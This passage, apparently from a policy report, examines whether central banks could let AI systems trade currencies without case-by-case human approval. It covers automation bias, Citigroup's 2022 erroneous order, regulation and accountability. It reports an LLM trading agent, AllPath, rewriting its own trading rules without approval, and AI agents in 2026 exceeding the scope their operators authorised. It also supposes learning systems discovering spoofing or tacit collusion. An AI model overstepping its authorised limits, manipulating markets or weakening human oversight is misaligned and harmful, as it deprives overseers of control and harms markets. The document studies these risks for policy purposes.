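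Danielsson calls the general problem "wrong way risk", because an AI system has the least information about the situations in which its decisions matter most. How banks and governments will react to severe stress becomes clear only when it happens. Designers can run thousands of simulated crises, but only of kinds they have thought of. Committee members have seldom lived through more than one or two crises, but they can study history and other countries. An LLM is trained on much of the same history, so it may be at less of a disadvantage. The programs whose only inputs are inflation and output have no comparable information.

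### From interest rates to currency intervention

A central bank could train an intervention program in the same way. The state might include the recent fall in the currency, the spread, the volume of waiting orders and the reserves left, and the action would be the number of dollars to sell in the next minute. The reward is hard to design. A program penalised only for price swings will spend all the reserves, while one penalised for every fall will defend a currency that ought to fall, for example after a government default.

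A program learning to intervene in currency markets would have even less data than one learning to set interest rates. One of Hinterlang and Tänzer's training runs can include up to 25,000 decisions, while Colombia's central bank held 38 options auctions in a decade. A simulator would have to supply nearly all the experience, including traders' reactions, and it could easily be wrong. If dollar sales always strengthened the currency in the simulator, the program would learn to expect an effect that the next-day results in Colombia contradict. Traders could also probe a live program with small sales to see when it started buying, and the Lucas critique would then apply within hours.

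Speed is little reason to let software set interest rates without approval, because a committee that meets eight times a year loses almost nothing by discussing a program's recommendation for a day. Delay does far more harm in a sudden currency crash, but that is where a learning system has the least evidence.

### Advice, or a formula that people can approve

Flak sees these programs as advisers, and so do Wang and colleagues. A committee could compare a program's recommendation with the Taylor rule's and ask why they differ. Disagreement between programs trained in different models would also be useful, because if one recommends 9.2% and another 5.7%, the committee learns that its answer depends on which model it believes.

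Danielsson doubts that AI systems brought in as advisers will remain advisers. He expects a system to earn trust by doing simple tasks well and then move on to harder ones, and he doubts that promises to always keep a human involved will hold while the system keeps saving money. Managing a bank's payments is a plausible starting point. Castro and colleagues, whom Hinterlang and Tänzer cite, have used reinforcement learning to work out how much money banks should set aside for payments. A bank finds out by the evening whether it set aside enough, so a program can build up a long record quickly. That record would be poor evidence of how the program would handle a run on the currency, but managers who had relied on the program for years might find the record persuasive.

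A central bank can also keep the learning separate from the decision. Hinterlang and Tänzer's simple rules each have three numbers. Once training ends, such a rule is in practice fixed, so a board can publish it, test it in other models and approve it in advance. The board could also inspect a small neural network once training had stopped. For a network with two inputs, a table of its outputs for inflation from 0 to 6% and output gaps from −5 to 3%, in steps of 0.1, has 4,941 entries. A chart of that table would have shown the strange rate cuts in an overheating economy. The networks that also use the previous quarter's inflation and output gap have four inputs, so the same table would need about 24 million entries.

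## Does a human approver catch bad interventions?

A board that can't predict what a learning system will do might insist on approving each of its actions. This only helps if the approver has time to examine each action and notices when something is wrong with it.

If a system proposes 10,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, a day's actions require about 83 hours of review, or eleven people working eight-hour days without a break. Ten thousand actions is a small number for trading software, and Knight Capital's faulty router made that many trades in about seven seconds.

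A firm can reduce the load by sending people only the doubtful cases, but it may not know how much review that will save. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 actions a day, that is about 33 hours of review against 25. A 76% target would be far too low for a system that spends public money. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Intervening that often may work for drafting documents, but not for a system that sends orders every second.

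Workload is a much weaker objection to having a human approve a central bank's own interventions, because there are usually few enough for one official to look at each one.

Approval of such rare decisions can still come too late, as in the earlier example of the official telephoned at night, or come in time only because nobody properly examined the action. The second failure is harder to detect, because the records show a prompt signature whether or not the approver considered the action. A short deadline meant to prevent late approvals also leaves less time for scrutiny.

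### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares but confirmed an order for $196 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, investigated, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed it directly into the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader put 58 million in the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

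The trader did check the total, but the field they checked relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could override all but 65 of them; those 65 were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

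| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspends orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

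Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the orders, or 94% of the basket. The trader's two confirmations stopped no orders beyond those the hard blocks had already cancelled. An execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which limited how much it sold before the trader cancelled.

Other people were supposed to monitor these orders, but the team that normally did so was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team sent an e-mail at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

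The trader found the mistake alone. At 09:07 a risk screen showed that the trading books had an $800 million exposure, and growing, that would gain from falling share prices. It should have shown an exposure of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. The trader traced this to the basket and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30. An index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a set of barristers' chambers.

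The trader was checking their own order, so the case is evidence about confirmation screens, not independent approvers. A colleague who knew the order should be $58 million might well have questioned a total of $196 billion. But the independent monitoring teams didn't catch the error in time either.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That is 69 times the intended order of $58 million, so the block would not have stopped a trader who typed one extra zero and ordered $580 million.

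Automatic limits also depend on people keeping them at sensible levels. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order when the share's price moved too far. Staff loosened this limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The PRA also found that traders had changed another limit 985 times in just over a year without the approval that company policy required.

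### An agent that rewrites its own rules

The approver at Citigroup barely looked, but the operator of AllPath, an LLM trading agent, could take as long as necessary to review a proposed change. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the agent trades American shares and options at live prices with pretend money. Each night it reviews the day and can propose changes to its own trading rules. Code then checks that the rules haven't changed since the agent read them, that the version number goes up, and that the agent isn't altering its own permissions or switching a strategy on or off.

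From 11 to 27 August 2026, a proposal that passed these checks also needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the agent's six proposals and vetoed the other two. The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was more than three days.

In both vetoed cases, prices had risen above the levels at which the agent planned to buy, and it proposed buying nearer the market price. The operator believed that the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to come back down. No code check could have raised this objection, because the proposals were valid and the disagreement was about future prices. Zhang does not report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the operator caught two errors or misjudged the market.

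One of the proposals the person approved corrected an error that the agent had found in the existing rules. A limit on the size of a holding was written as "less than 12", meaning 12%, but the system recorded a 12% holding as 0.12. The condition was therefore always true, and the limit had no effect.

From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, the agent's nightly revisions took effect without approval. It made 56, each within about two minutes of proposing it, and the code rejected none. The revisions added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, so the removals represent at most eight separate judgements. Zhang also notes that an operator may remove a rule that wasn't a mistake. An eight-day delay is tolerable with simulated money, but a currency crisis could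 be over in that time.

Changes that the operator and the agent drafted in chat still needed approval. The operator approved 53 of these and rejected one, while newer drafts replaced another three. The operator may have asked for many of the changes, so we can't tell from the high approval rate whether they reviewed the drafts carefully or approved them out of habit.

Some of the most serious faults never came up for approval. Four strategies sat in draft for days with their stop-losses (instructions to sell after a set fall) inactive, while every screen showed them as normal. A broker's reply that lacked an order number also caused the software to record trades that had never happened. The operator found both problems, the second by reading the trading journal.

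The evidence comes from one operator, who is the paper's first author and later explained the vetoes from memory. Real losses might make an operator more careful, or more anxious and prone to interfere. Market conditions and the kinds of proposal also changed between the two periods. A loss limit that would have restored human approval was never reached, so it remains untested. The study shows that a person can object to proposals that the code has no rule for rejecting, but it can't establish which arrangement is safer.

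### Deferring to the machine

AllPath's operator had firm views about semiconductors, but an approver with no view of their own is more likely to accept what the software proposes. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The EU's AI Act mentions it by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

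Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can plant errors and count how many doctors notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

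Even people trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

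The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. But bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below baseline.

Other research finds less deference to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other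 at 3.9%, and both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. The size of the bias on a trading desk is therefore uncertain, and an approver there might be as likely to block a good intervention as to approve a bad one.

An approver's own incentives matter too. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants knew which kind they had, but were as likely to follow the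 discriminatory system as the fair one. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the rate at 55%. Random choices would match the advice about half the time, so participants did not simply defer to the AI. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and in follow-up interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A trader who is paid for profit has a similar conflict when asked to approve an order that would make money but unsettle the market.

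### What makes an error visible

People are much better at catching errors when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when it failed a check, but when the code passed, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. An intervention based on a misreading of the market would resemble faulty code that passes its checks, because the order would be valid and the purchase would go through normally.

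Showing the approver more of the agent's work may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying an agent's steps in three studies with 12 people each. People found errors faster with the final design, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the older display. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

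The effort needed to reject an intervention also affects whether approvers catch bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A bank that lets officials approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusal would invite the same behaviour.

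Warnings can help if they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, some of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The ratings came from three different LLMs, which could all be wrong at the same time in an unfamiliar crisis.

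### Faults in a currency purchase

Suppose a central bank's software proposes to buy $50 million of the national currency at 02:03, and an official has 30 seconds to approve it. The table compares how the official and a pre-trade control would deal with five possible faults.

| Fault | Pre-trade control | Official |
|---|---|---|
| The order is for $50 billion | Blocks it if someone has set a suitable limit | Should notice, but may click through |
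| The price is an hour old | Blocks it if the code checks the time of the price | Probably misses it, because the price looks plausible |
| The bank has already spent its $500 million | Blocks it | Notices only if the screen shows the running total |
| The government has just defaulted | Lets it through | Can refuse, if the news has reached them |
| The software should be buying but has stopped | Has no order to block | Has no proposal to examine |

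Code is a better check than the official when people can describe the fault in advance and measure it. The official is most useful in the fourth case, which depends on a fact outside the software's data. The fifth case needs an alarm or a regular inspection. After finding the inactive strategies, AllPath's operator added a permanent "not monitored" label to every screen where they appeared.

Even with more time, an official would miss some bad purchases and refuse some good ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of a currency desk's 1,000 proposed purchases are bad, and an official catches 30% of those, in line with Biro's result, but also refuses 5% of the good ones. The official stops six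 bad purchases and 49 good ones, so approval is worthwhile only if a bad purchase does more than about eight times as much damage as a good one prevents. That could easily be true of a large commitment of reserves during a long decline, but it is much less likely for a single $50 million purchase when the order book is briefly empty.

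## What does the law require, and who answers for an automated intervention?

Trading law in Europe, Britain and the United States allows firms to use automated trading programs without a person approving each order, but firms must have people approve the program, build limits into it, watch it and be able to stop it. Public authorities work under different laws, which state who may intervene in the currency market. Legislators wrote most of these laws long before software could have intervened.

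### The European rules on trading programs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets out the detailed rules for investment firms that use algorithms to trade financial instruments such as shares, bonds and futures.

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the program away from live markets; limit its prices, order sizes, positions and trading venues; have a person chosen by senior management authorise it |
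| Before each order | Automatically block abnormal prices, values and volumes |
| During trading | Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor the program, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| After a substantial change | Test again and have the designated person authorise the new version |
| Every year | Check every system and strategy, and test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

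RTS 6 therefore combines advance approval, supervision with the power to stop trading, and review afterwards. It reserves case-by-case approval for exceptions. If a firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times must switch off until a staff member re-enables it. This use of approvers is sensible because such cases should be rare.

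The emergency powers have limits. The pound's slide in 2016 lasted 19 seconds, so an alert that took the full five seconds would have left a person 14 seconds to react. A kill switch also cancels only orders that have not yet traded.

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA adds its own rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Another law firm, CMS, reports that an FCA review found most firms understood their obligations but varied significantly in how well they met them.

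### Retraining as a change that needs approval

In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains how national supervisors should apply these rules. The briefing followed an inquiry into pre-trade controls that began after Citigroup's mistaken basket set off the 2022 crash in Nordic shares. The briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026).

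According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if software chooses an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises the order. Human sign-off therefore doesn't excuse a firm from testing its software or blocking bad orders. The rules don't cover a program that only points out an opportunity, provided the trader carries out the trade without an algorithm.

ESMA also addresses the weakness of Citigroup's pop-ups. Firms must have hard blocks, and a limit that a trader can override does not count as one. For softer warnings, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as retyping the order. Limits must apply both to the whole order and to the smaller orders an execution algorithm splits it into.

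The passage on changes matters most for learning systems. ESMA counts any modification that may alter a program's behaviour as material, and gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example. The law lets software trade without human approval of each trade, but a person must authorise each substantial update. A European firm that let an agent rewrite its own trading rules without approval, as AllPath did with pretend money, would therefore probably break RTS 6.

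It is less clear how this applies to an agent whose memory grows with every trade. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm could reasonably conclude that it should retest such an agent regularly, but the briefing sets no interval.

ESMA also expects trading algorithms to be explainable. It bases this on the RTS 6 requirement that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work. That is a rather weak basis, since someone can understand in general how a neural network learns without being able to explain why it made a particular trade.

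### The American market access rule

The United States adopted its main rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or lend their access to customers. These brokers must maintain controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or are obviously mistaken. *Market Access*, by the American brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, quotes the rule's aims, which include protecting "the stability of the financial system". Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes regular testing as the basis for that certification.

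Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under this rule. The SEC had to show only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt the market. The penalty was $12 million, a small fraction of what Knight had already lost.

Neither the European nor the American rule covers ordinary spot currency trades, because these trades are neither financial instruments under EU law nor securities under American law. Currency futures are financial instruments in the EU, so RTS 6 covers them. Dealers in the spot market mostly follow the FX Global Code, voluntary principles that central banks and dealers wrote together. Formal controls are therefore weakest in the market where a central bank would usually intervene.

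### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, AI used for algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, although the list is subject to annual review. The list's financial entries concern decisions about individuals. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* says the relevant part covers public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.

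Even if legislators added trading to the list, the act would not require approval of each trade. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system's designers to make effective oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it "in a safe state". The requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and has exceptions.

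A safe state is hard to define for a program halfway through defending a currency. If the program stops after spending $250 million of a planned $500 million, traders may conclude that the central bank has given up. RTS 6 raises a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down a program without creating disorderly trading. In both cases, designers have to plan for what happens after someone stops the program.

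Regulators would also have to decide how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators using a checklist would have confirmed that Citigroup's trader received warnings and could cancel the order. They might have discovered that traders clicked past the warnings if they had run an experiment with planted false orders.

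Under the European Commission's current timetable, firms have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the rules for systems on the main high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for those covering AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates set in the original act.

### Who answers for a firm's software

RTS 6 explicitly makes a firm responsible for its trading software, including software it bought. ESMA adds that no contract can transfer this responsibility. Yet British firms in the survey described earlier reported relying heavily on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract may let a firm recover money from a supplier, but the firm still answers to the regulator.

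British law can also hold a named manager responsible. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager answers for a defined part of the business. The Financial Services and Markets Act lets a regulator punish a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that part of the business and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. This applies even if the manager didn't approve the trade or know about it.

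The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, gives an idea of what regulators consider reasonable. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers lost access. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023, partly because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. A manager who deployed a learning system without properly checking its vendor's assurances would be in a similar position.

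A manager who has tested the system, capped its orders and arranged monitoring may have done everything reasonable. If the system then does serious damage in an unforeseen way, the firm may still owe a fine or compensation, but perhaps no individual has done anything wrong. Requiring a signature on every order would let investigators identify who approved it. But given how often approvers miss errors, that person might be blamed for harm they had no realistic chance of preventing.

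### Manipulation without intent

Some offences depend on what a person meant to do. American law defines spoofing as placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, who had used a program to do this in futures markets. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys, so prosecutors could use those instructions as evidence of his intent.

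A learning system told only to maximise profit might discover the same trick by trial and error. Its designers would not have asked for decoys, and investigators would find no code describing them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Yavar Bathaee (2018) argues that the usual legal tests fail in such cases. He proposes relaxing them when a system is opaque or works without supervision, so that its owner could be liable for carelessness.

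Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can impose a fine for manipulation without proving intent. An order can be manipulative if it is likely to give a misleading signal or hold a price at an artificial level, and the regulation mentions algorithmic trading by name. Criminal punishment generally does require intent, so sending anyone to prison is much harder. American courts accept proof of recklessness instead of intent in many securities fraud cases. A firm that saw its program spoofing in tests and deployed it anyway would face legal trouble in both the EU and the United States.

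The law has a wider gap on collusion, because European and American competition law both test for an agreement or some kind of coordination between firms. Programs that independently learn to hold back, like those in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, may therefore harm a market without breaking competition law.

### Who may order a currency intervention

The Market Abuse Regulation exempts trades that EU governments and central banks make for exchange-rate policy. The exemption is necessary because an intervention is an attempt to move a price. The European Central Bank (ECB) may buy euros to push the rate to a chosen level as part of its job, but a private trader who did the same could face an investigation. The exemption is justified because someone with legal authority chose to intervene for a public purpose.

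| Place | Who decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The finance minister | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| United States, Treasury funds | The Treasury Secretary, subject to the President's approval | Gold Reserve Act of 1934 and later amendments |
| United States, Federal Reserve funds | The Federal Reserve's policy committee | Federal Reserve Act |
| Euro area | The ECB, within any general guidance from EU governments | EU treaties and the ECB's statute |

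None of these laws requires a signature on each purchase. The Japanese act requires the minister to try to stabilise the yen by trading currency and taking other necessary measures. A minister who approved a trigger, a lot size and a cap could plausibly claim to be meeting that duty.

The wording of American law is the hardest to reconcile with automation. The Treasury pays for its interventions from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, and the fund's statute forbids any use in which "direct control and custody pass from the President and the Secretary". If the Secretary approved a fixed rule and could stop it at any moment, control would probably stay with them. That would be much harder to argue for a learning system that chose when to intervene and how much to spend. Another statute lets the Secretary delegate powers to officers and employees of the Treasury, a group that does not include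 software.

The closest precedent in the euro area concerns a scheme for steadying prices. In the 1950s the authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market let two outside bodies run a fund that evened out the cost of imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges it had to pay. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the authority's. The judgment concerned outside organisations, so it applies to an ECB program only by analogy. If it does apply, the ECB could let software follow the 3% rule from the first section, but not an instruction to "keep the euro stable".

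### Can a computer make a legal decision?

Courts elsewhere have had to decide whether a computer's output counts as an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his tax debt. The majority held that no decision had been made, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge disagreed and warned that the law would have to adapt to automated decisions.

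A currency trade differs from a letter because the seller has a contract and will want to be paid however the central bank's software reached its decision. That process might still matter if someone argued that the bank had acted outside its powers.

Legislators can authorise automated decisions and specify who is responsible for them. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that even without such a law, American agencies could use machine learning for many decisions. Officials would still choose the system's goal, and courts already let agencies rely on complicated instruments and models. This argument is persuasive for a system with a narrow, measurable goal. It is less persuasive for exchange-rate policy, which has several conflicting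 goals, because deciding how much weight to give each is a large part of the decision.

The law therefore seems to permit a fixed intervention rule more readily than a learning system with broad discretion. This interpretation relies on statutes written for other purposes, and no court appears to have tested it.

### Congress and the Federal Reserve's formula

The nearest political debate concerned American interest rates. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 that would have required the Federal Reserve to publish a formula for setting its interest rate. Within 48 hours of each policy meeting, the Fed would have had to send Congress the formula and its numbers, explain how the formula differed from a version of the Taylor rule written into the bill, and let government auditors check that the Fed had complied.

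Supporters, including John Taylor, argued that a published rule would make policy more predictable and easier for Congress to judge. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, had told a House committee in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". She wanted to remain free to respond to circumstances that a formula left out, such as the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. The Senate passed neither bill.

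Even under these bills, the Federal Reserve would have chosen its own interest-rate rule and could have departed from it when conditions changed, as long as it explained why. Members of Congress who distrusted the central bank's discretion still wanted people to be able to overrule the formula. They also assumed they would learn something from a published formula. Taylor's rule has only a few numbers, so a legislator can work out how the prescribed rate changes if inflation rises by a point. Congress would learn almost nothing from a large neural network, even if the Federal Reserve published every number in it.

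### Who should choose the winners and losers?

Suppose the legal obstacles disappeared. There would still be an argument that a person ought to choose each intervention:

1. An intervention makes some people richer and others poorer.
2. In a democracy, such choices belong to someone the public can hold to account.
3. The public cannot hold software to account.
4. So an accountable person must choose each intervention.

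Interventions transfer wealth. If one moves the dollar from 160 yen to 155, a company that imports $100 million of fuel saves 500 million yen, and an exporter with $100 million of sales loses the same amount. Taxpayers also share in the gains and losses on the reserves. The transfers are smaller when the order book is empty for a few minutes and the price would have recovered anyway. A purchase then mostly protects people who would have sold at an absurd price through standing orders, at the expense of whoever would have bought from them.

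Accountability is more complicated because central bankers are unelected. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators may delegate to independent officials if the legislators themselves set a clear goal and make the big choices about who gains and loses. Japan and the United States partly meet this standard by giving finance ministries the leading role in intervention. So an accountable person must at least set the terms for decisions, even if they don't make every one.

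Software can't resign or lose an election, so people have to answer for its interventions. A board can do this by approving a rule in advance, without choosing each intervention itself. This is in some ways fairer than deciding case by case, because the board doesn't yet know which companies will need help, and those companies have less opportunity to lobby for it. Legislators make the same kind of choice when they pass a tax law or, as in the EU's carbon market, write a formula that moves billions of euros without further votes.

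This reply works for rules that people can read, because critics can object before the first purchase. With a learning system, neither the board nor its critics know in advance which falls the system will resist. If it repeatedly supports the currency just before importers pay their bills, the board has favoured importers without deciding to.

A legislature can ask a finance minister for reasons, compare them with what happened and remove a minister whose reasons are bad. An LLM is harder to hold to account this way, although defenders of learning systems can point out that voters accept ministers whose minds they can't read and whose decisions they can't predict. The LLM can also produce reasons, but they may not describe what led to the trade, and the board would have to defend a decision that it could not explain.

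The objection weakens as the limits tighten. If a board lets a learning system spend at most $500 million in a night, and only after a 3% fall, the board has made most of the decision and delegated the timing. If the board instead let it spend 15 trillion yen, the amount Japan spent in the summer of 2026, and set no trigger, the software would be making exchange-rate policy.

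## What could replace case-by-case approval?

Requiring a person to approve everything an AI agent does is unlikely to be realistic, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the speech on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called her remarks a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

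Breeden said that more sophisticated governance might be needed but did not settle on a design. The proposals range from spending caps in software to central-bank lending that starts automatically. They deal with different failures, so an authority would probably need more than one.

### Limits outside the model

The simplest proposal is to subject AI agents and central banks' own software to the kind of pre-trade controls that European law already requires of trading firms. A separate program checks each order against preset limits. The agent can't edit this program, and only the program holds the passwords for the trading platforms.

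The table applies such limits to the central bank from the first section, whose software may spend up to $500 million after a 3% fall at night.

| Limit | Example | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $50 million an order, $500 million a night | A mistyped or endlessly repeated order |
| Speed | $50 million a minute | Spending everything before anyone can react |
| Loss | Stop buying once the purchases have lost $25 million at market prices | Buying all the way down in a real collapse |
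| Duration | Permission ends at 06:00 | A program that keeps running after its purpose has passed |

The limit on how fast the software can spend should depend on how long an official takes to respond. If the software spends r dollars a minute and the official needs T minutes, it can spend r × T before anyone stops it. At $50 million a minute with a ten-minute response, it can spend the whole $500 million. If the board is willing to risk only $250 million and the official needs 25 minutes, the software should spend no more than $10 million a minute.

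These limits would have helped in the two best-documented failures at individual firms. Knight Capital had a position limit that no software enforced, and Citigroup's trader could dismiss the warning about the total.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. A cap written into an agent's instructions works only if the model complies, so it is much weaker than one that separate software enforces.

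The loss limit needs more care than the others. Traders who guess that the central bank will stop at a $25 million loss have a reason to push the price down until it does. The bank should therefore keep the figure secret, and when losses reach it, the software should call an official to decide whether to continue.

A more serious weakness of limits on individual firms is that they don't limit the market as a whole. If 40 firms may each sell $250 million, together they can sell $10 billion without any firm breaking its limit. A central bank's own program doesn't have this problem, because there is only one. For private firms, a regulator would need other tools as well.

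Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which would address this more directly. A firm's agent might, for example, maximise

score = profit − λ × extra fall in the price,

where λ is the penalty for each percentage point by which its sales push the market down. Suppose that selling now would save the firm $2 million but lower the price by one point. With λ at $3 million, the score is −$1 million, so the agent waits. However, the firm then bears the whole cost of waiting, while its competitors share the benefit. Few firms would choose a high λ unless a regulator made them all do so, and the regulator would find it hard to check that a learning system had really absorbed the penalty. A cap is cruder but much easier to inspect.

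### Human approval for the largest decisions

People could still approve actions above a certain size. Approval is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed the damage done by waiting. Let S be the size of the purchase, p the chance that it is a bad one, d the share of bad purchases that the approver catches, ℓ the fraction of the money lost on a bad purchase, and D the damage caused by the delay. Approval is worthwhile if

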